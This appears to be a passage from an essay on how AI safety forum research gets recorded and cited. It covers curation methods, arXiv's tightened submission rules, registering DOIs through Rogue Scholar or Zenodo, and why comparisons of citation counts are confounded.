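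kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, if each curator accepts 50 of 200 candidates and 40 of those are the same, they also both reject 140, so they agree on 90% of the candidates. Two people who each accepted a quarter of the candidates at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so kappa is about 0.73. That is reasonably good, but the curators should still discuss the 20 disagreements and write down why they settled each one as they did.

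Next, the curators should ask the authors for corrections. Almost all the organizations that Riedel and Deibel contacted replied. Authors also know things that readers cannot work out. In a comment on the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, one researcher explained that a project was about a different subject from the agenda it was listed under, although a problem from that agenda had inspired it. The next year, a researcher mentioned that they were missing from the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and the team added a section.

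Specific questions will probably work better than a general request for comments. The curators could ask where the idea came from, whether there was an earlier post or talk, and whether the author knew of a particular predecessor at the time. They should label the answers as recollections and keep them separate from written citations, because people forget and may stand to gain credit. They also need to invite corrections publicly, since writing only to the authors on the list would miss anyone wrongly left off it.

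Finally, the curators should publish the list as a dated file that anyone can download, and keep old versions available when they correct it. Each entry needs every known title and address, the evidence for each connection, and the dates when the work first became public and when it was formally published. Riedel and Deibel replaced a preprint's date with the journal's once the journal version came out, so they listed one paper under 2020 even though it had been available since at least 2017. They also kept rejected and borderline papers in their library, with labels, so that others could reconsider those decisions. But nobody could export the library from its web page, so anyone who wanted a version newer than the December 2020 snapshot had to write and ask for it.

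## Giving posts a formal copy or a permanent identifier

Scraping and hand-built lists recover citations that databases missed. Authors can prevent some of these omissions by putting a formal copy of a post on arXiv, which usually means rewriting it as a paper, or by getting a DOI for the post as it stands.

### The case for arXiv

In August 2022 a LessWrong user urged others to put their best forum research on arXiv, mainly to reach more readers. Google Scholar lists arXiv papers with their citation counts, so a paper with a few citations attracts readers, some of whom cite it too. The user also thought that an arXiv paper would protect an author's claim to an idea, and that researchers would be more comfortable citing it in a conference paper. The user said submission would take less than an hour if everything went well, but thought most LessWrong posts didn't belong on arXiv.

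One commenter who wrote evidence summaries for companies and governments almost always left out anything that wasn't in Google Scholar or a publication repository.

Some commenters who had chosen to convert a post also gave anecdotal figures on the effort and benefits. David Manheim described three papers that started as forum work. One, on how a measure can fail once people start optimizing for it, had 7 citations in its first year and 50 more after that. The other two had been out for about a year, and Google showed no citations for either.

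One of those two began as a post by Issa Rice about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents. Rice guessed the post took less than 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading and thinking, and logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim, the co-author, spent another 20 to 60 hours and was surprised that the total came to nearly 150. Manheim thought the extra writing, figures and citations improved the work, but the scholarly style and the struggle with page margins did not.

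Neel Nanda printed the grokking post to a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, which rejected it as a blog post. Nanda then paid someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, and arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason. The quality of the research doesn't seem to have been the problem, since one arXiv moderator reportedly thought well of it, and a rewritten paper with more authors reached arXiv in January 2023. Other people had no trouble, including a commenter with 28 arXiv papers, none in computer science, who usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one.

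### The case for staying on the forum

In March 2023, David Krueger, an academic machine learning researcher, wrote on LessWrong about urging AI safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. They had replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger suggested that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow. Krueger also suspected that staying unpublished shielded researchers from competition, which some readers found implausible because anyone can open a forum post.

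A former neuroscientist replied that journals are slow and that their reviewers discuss a paper in private, while forum readers argue about it in public. Another researcher objected that, for some people, getting results into a conference could cut their other work by half or more, especially if it affected which projects they chose. This researcher had reached many neuroscientists through direct contact, probably far more than the same effort spent on journal papers would have reached. The effort of formal publication is even harder to justify for the small results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, or for a negative result that took an afternoon.

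Manheim answered that authors bear the burden of publishing while other people get most of the benefit, so authors will publish too little even if they judge their own burden correctly. Manheim also thought reviewers would quickly find that some forum work was incomplete or repeated existing research. The usual forum history of sparse autoencoders supports this somewhat, since it leaves out the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues. Several people who worked in machine learning said that they or their colleagues found forum posts harder to follow than papers.

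Posting to arXiv only partly reduces the time authors need. Manheim and others pointed out that it offers much of the benefit without conference review, though also without reviewers' comments. But authors still have to do most of the writing. Rice's 89 hours went into an arXiv paper, so they included no time spent satisfying conference reviewers.

### What arXiv accepts now

The advice from 2022 is out of date because arXiv has tightened its rules repeatedly since October 2025. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and attributes part of the growth to AI tools.

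arXiv now considers review articles and position papers in computer science only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference (*Attention Authors*, 2025). This change matters most for forum writing. The Decoder points out that ordinary research papers are unaffected. In January 2026, arXiv also began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Until then, an academic email address had been enough, according to Gault (2026).

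In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Invented references are one of the main targets, so authors who use a language model to turn a post's links into a formal bibliography have a strong reason to check every entry.

Since 1 October, each person may submit two new papers per calendar month and have three under consideration at once. The limit applies only to the submitter, not to co-authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A company research team could do the same. Rejected papers count towards the limit (Avasthi, 2026), so two failed attempts like Nanda's could use up a month's allowance. Avasthi objects that the rule ties the pace of science to volunteer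 moderators' spare time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap, so it may change.

arXiv's standing rules on content also exclude a lot of forum writing. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things arXiv typically refuses. Negative results are not on the list. *moderating principles* (2022), a guide on a Harvard blog, explains that a sketch of an idea doesn't qualify, but a later article with results can, whether they are positive or negative.

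| Kind of post | Likely outcome in arXiv's computer science section |
|---|---|
| Full experiment with methods and results | Eligible, if it reads like a paper |
| Substantial negative result | Eligible on the same terms |
| Single small finding, as in *Circuits Updates* | Probably too short |
| Research agenda or statement of position | Only after peer review |
| Survey of the field | Only after peer review |
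| Short reply to another post | Normally eligible only if the original is on arXiv |

Under these rules, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would probably count as a position paper and the annual shallow reviews as surveys, so a journal or conference would have to accept them first.

arXiv's rule on replies would affect the neuron dispute. arXiv accepts comments too slight to be full papers, but only on works already on arXiv, with rare exceptions for which the author must give the original's DOI. Goodfire's companion paper had neither an arXiv number nor a DOI, so a short forum reply to it would probably have been rejected, however good it was. An author may also submit only one comment on a given paper and has to add any later points as a new version. A series of exchanges on a forum would therefore become one or two arXiv entries.

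### A DOI for the post itself

A post doesn't have to become a paper to get a DOI, so registering one avoids most of the work of conversion. Martin Fenner launched Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, in 2023. According to Rogue Scholar's *DOI registration*, every post in the archive has a DOI from Crossref or DataCite. For most blogs, the archive registers each new post automatically, and a blog can limit this to posts with certain tags. A company could use a tag to register its research posts but not its product announcements.

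Registering a DOI also means promising that the link will keep working. In *scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus*, Crossref explains that it wanted its own blog to stay available even if its website went offline. That was starting to look like a sizeable project, so Crossref handed the job to Rogue Scholar.

Rogue Scholar has also collected references from posts since June 2023. According to an undated count, it had registered 1,114 posts with references at Crossref, a small part of an archive that now holds 4,515 posts from 2008 alone. In early 2025 the archive launched a tool that tracks citations of its posts in scholarly literature, and about six months later it put the tool into full production (*Rogue Scholar citation tracking launches to production*, 2025).

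Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives a DataCite DOI to almost any research file a user uploads, and checks far less than arXiv does. It hosts an *Open Letter* (2026) by an independent researcher who objects to arXiv's endorsement rule. arXiv would probably have refused the letter as an opinion piece. Some universities offer a similar service to their own staff and students. In response to arXiv's 2025 rule, Stanford Libraries invited Stanford authors to deposit reviews and position papers in its repository and get a DOI immediately.

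The routes differ in which databases will have a record and in how the reference list reaches those databases. The last two columns of this table are partly inferred from the sources each database takes in.

| Route | What an author needs | Databases likely to have a record | How references reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Endorsement for a first paper, then a moderator's approval | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Google Scholar | Software extracts them from the paper |
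| Zenodo | An account and a file | OpenAlex, perhaps only among its optional records; others uncertain | With the DOI if the author enters each one with an identifier; otherwise from the PDF, if at all |
| Rogue Scholar | A blog that belongs to the archive | Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for posts with Crossref DOIs | With the DOI, if Rogue Scholar has collected them |

A post with a DOI but no reference list gets a cited-only record, so databases can count citations to the post but can't trace citations through it to earlier work. This may happen when an author uploads a PDF to Zenodo and enters nothing else.

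OpenCitations could cover the references in a Rogue Scholar post better than those in an arXiv paper, because Rogue Scholar can deposit a post's references with Crossref, OpenCitations' main source. An arXiv paper's references are usually only in the paper itself, which OpenCitations doesn't process. But if a registered post cited the logit lens post, OpenCitations still wouldn't link the two, because the logit lens post has no DOI.

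A forum author who wants a post's references recorded with its DOI should add a proper reference list at the end, which takes minutes if the links are already in the text. The list also helps Google Scholar and anyone who scrapes the page.

### Whether formal copies bring more citations

Manheim's 57 citations for one paper and none for two others can't show how much arXiv contributed to citations, because nobody knows how often people would have cited the original posts. Comparing all converted posts with all unconverted ones wouldn't isolate arXiv's effect either, because authors tend to convert their best work.

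Suppose a forum has 20 excellent posts that will each get 30 citations and 80 ordinary posts that will each get 3, whether or not anyone converts them. Authors convert 15 of the excellent posts and 5 of the ordinary ones. The converted posts then average about 23 citations and the rest about 5, even though conversion had no effect on citations.

Studies of journal articles have the same difficulty. Fu and Hughey found in 2019 that life science articles with a preprint had 36% more citations than articles without one. They adjusted for differences such as subfield and number of authors, but no adjustment can fully account for how good an author thought the work was.

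Random assignment avoids this problem. In a 2008 trial, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in physiology journals free to read. Readers downloaded these articles more often, but researchers were no more likely to cite them within a year. This result applies only loosely to forum posts, which are already free. A formal copy mainly makes a post easier to find in academic searches and more respectable to cite, and the trial did not test either of these effects.

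Nobody appears to have run such a trial on forum posts, but one would be fairly easy. A forum could choose research posts whose authors agree to take part, register DOIs for a random half and compare how often each half is cited after two years. The researchers would have to count citations by searching the text of papers, because a database would show more citations for the registered posts just because they had records, even if no more papers cited them.

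Formal copies are therefore worth making even if they don't attract more citations. If 20 papers already cite a post and a database shows none of them, a record that lets the database show 16 is already useful.

### Later dates, extra versions and old posts

A formal copy can make a work seem newer than it is. Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seek power reached arXiv more than a year after it was first published, so anyone who dates it by its arXiv number will place it too late. The refusal-direction paper had the same problem, with a shorter delay. Authors can help by putting the original date and web address on the first page of the copy and in arXiv's comments field.

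A second version can also divide a work's citations between two records, and readers may keep citing the version they saw first, as they seem to do with Thread articles. Authors who plan a formal copy should make it early and put their preferred reference at the top of the original post. Keeping the same title helps databases match the versions. Zenodo gives each version of a file its own DOI, plus one that covers all versions. Authors should recommend the DOI that covers all versions unless the exact version matters.

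Authors give arXiv an irrevocable licence, and arXiv won't remove a paper just because its author has changed their mind. Authors can upload corrected versions, and arXiv limits these much less strictly than new papers, but somebody has to remember to do it each time the post changes.

Old posts are the hardest to turn into papers. Their authors may have left the field, and few people will spend 100 hours on a paper about something they worked out in 2020. In 2022, readers suggested paying one person to convert the best posts. arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* now make this difficult, because they allow people to submit someone else's work only under limited conditions. Even with permission, one person could submit at most 24 papers a year.

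For these posts, an archive looks much more promising. Rogue Scholar has archived 16,463 posts from a single blog, *Open Access News*, which was active from 2003 to 2010. The archive runs on about €4,000 a year plus a great deal of unpaid work. It was built for blogs, so a forum with thousands of authors might need a different arrangement, including a way to get their permission. But LessWrong already gives every post a permanent ID and stores the links between posts, which is most of the information needed to register a DOI with references. The logit lens post could get a record without nostalgebraist having to rewrite anything.
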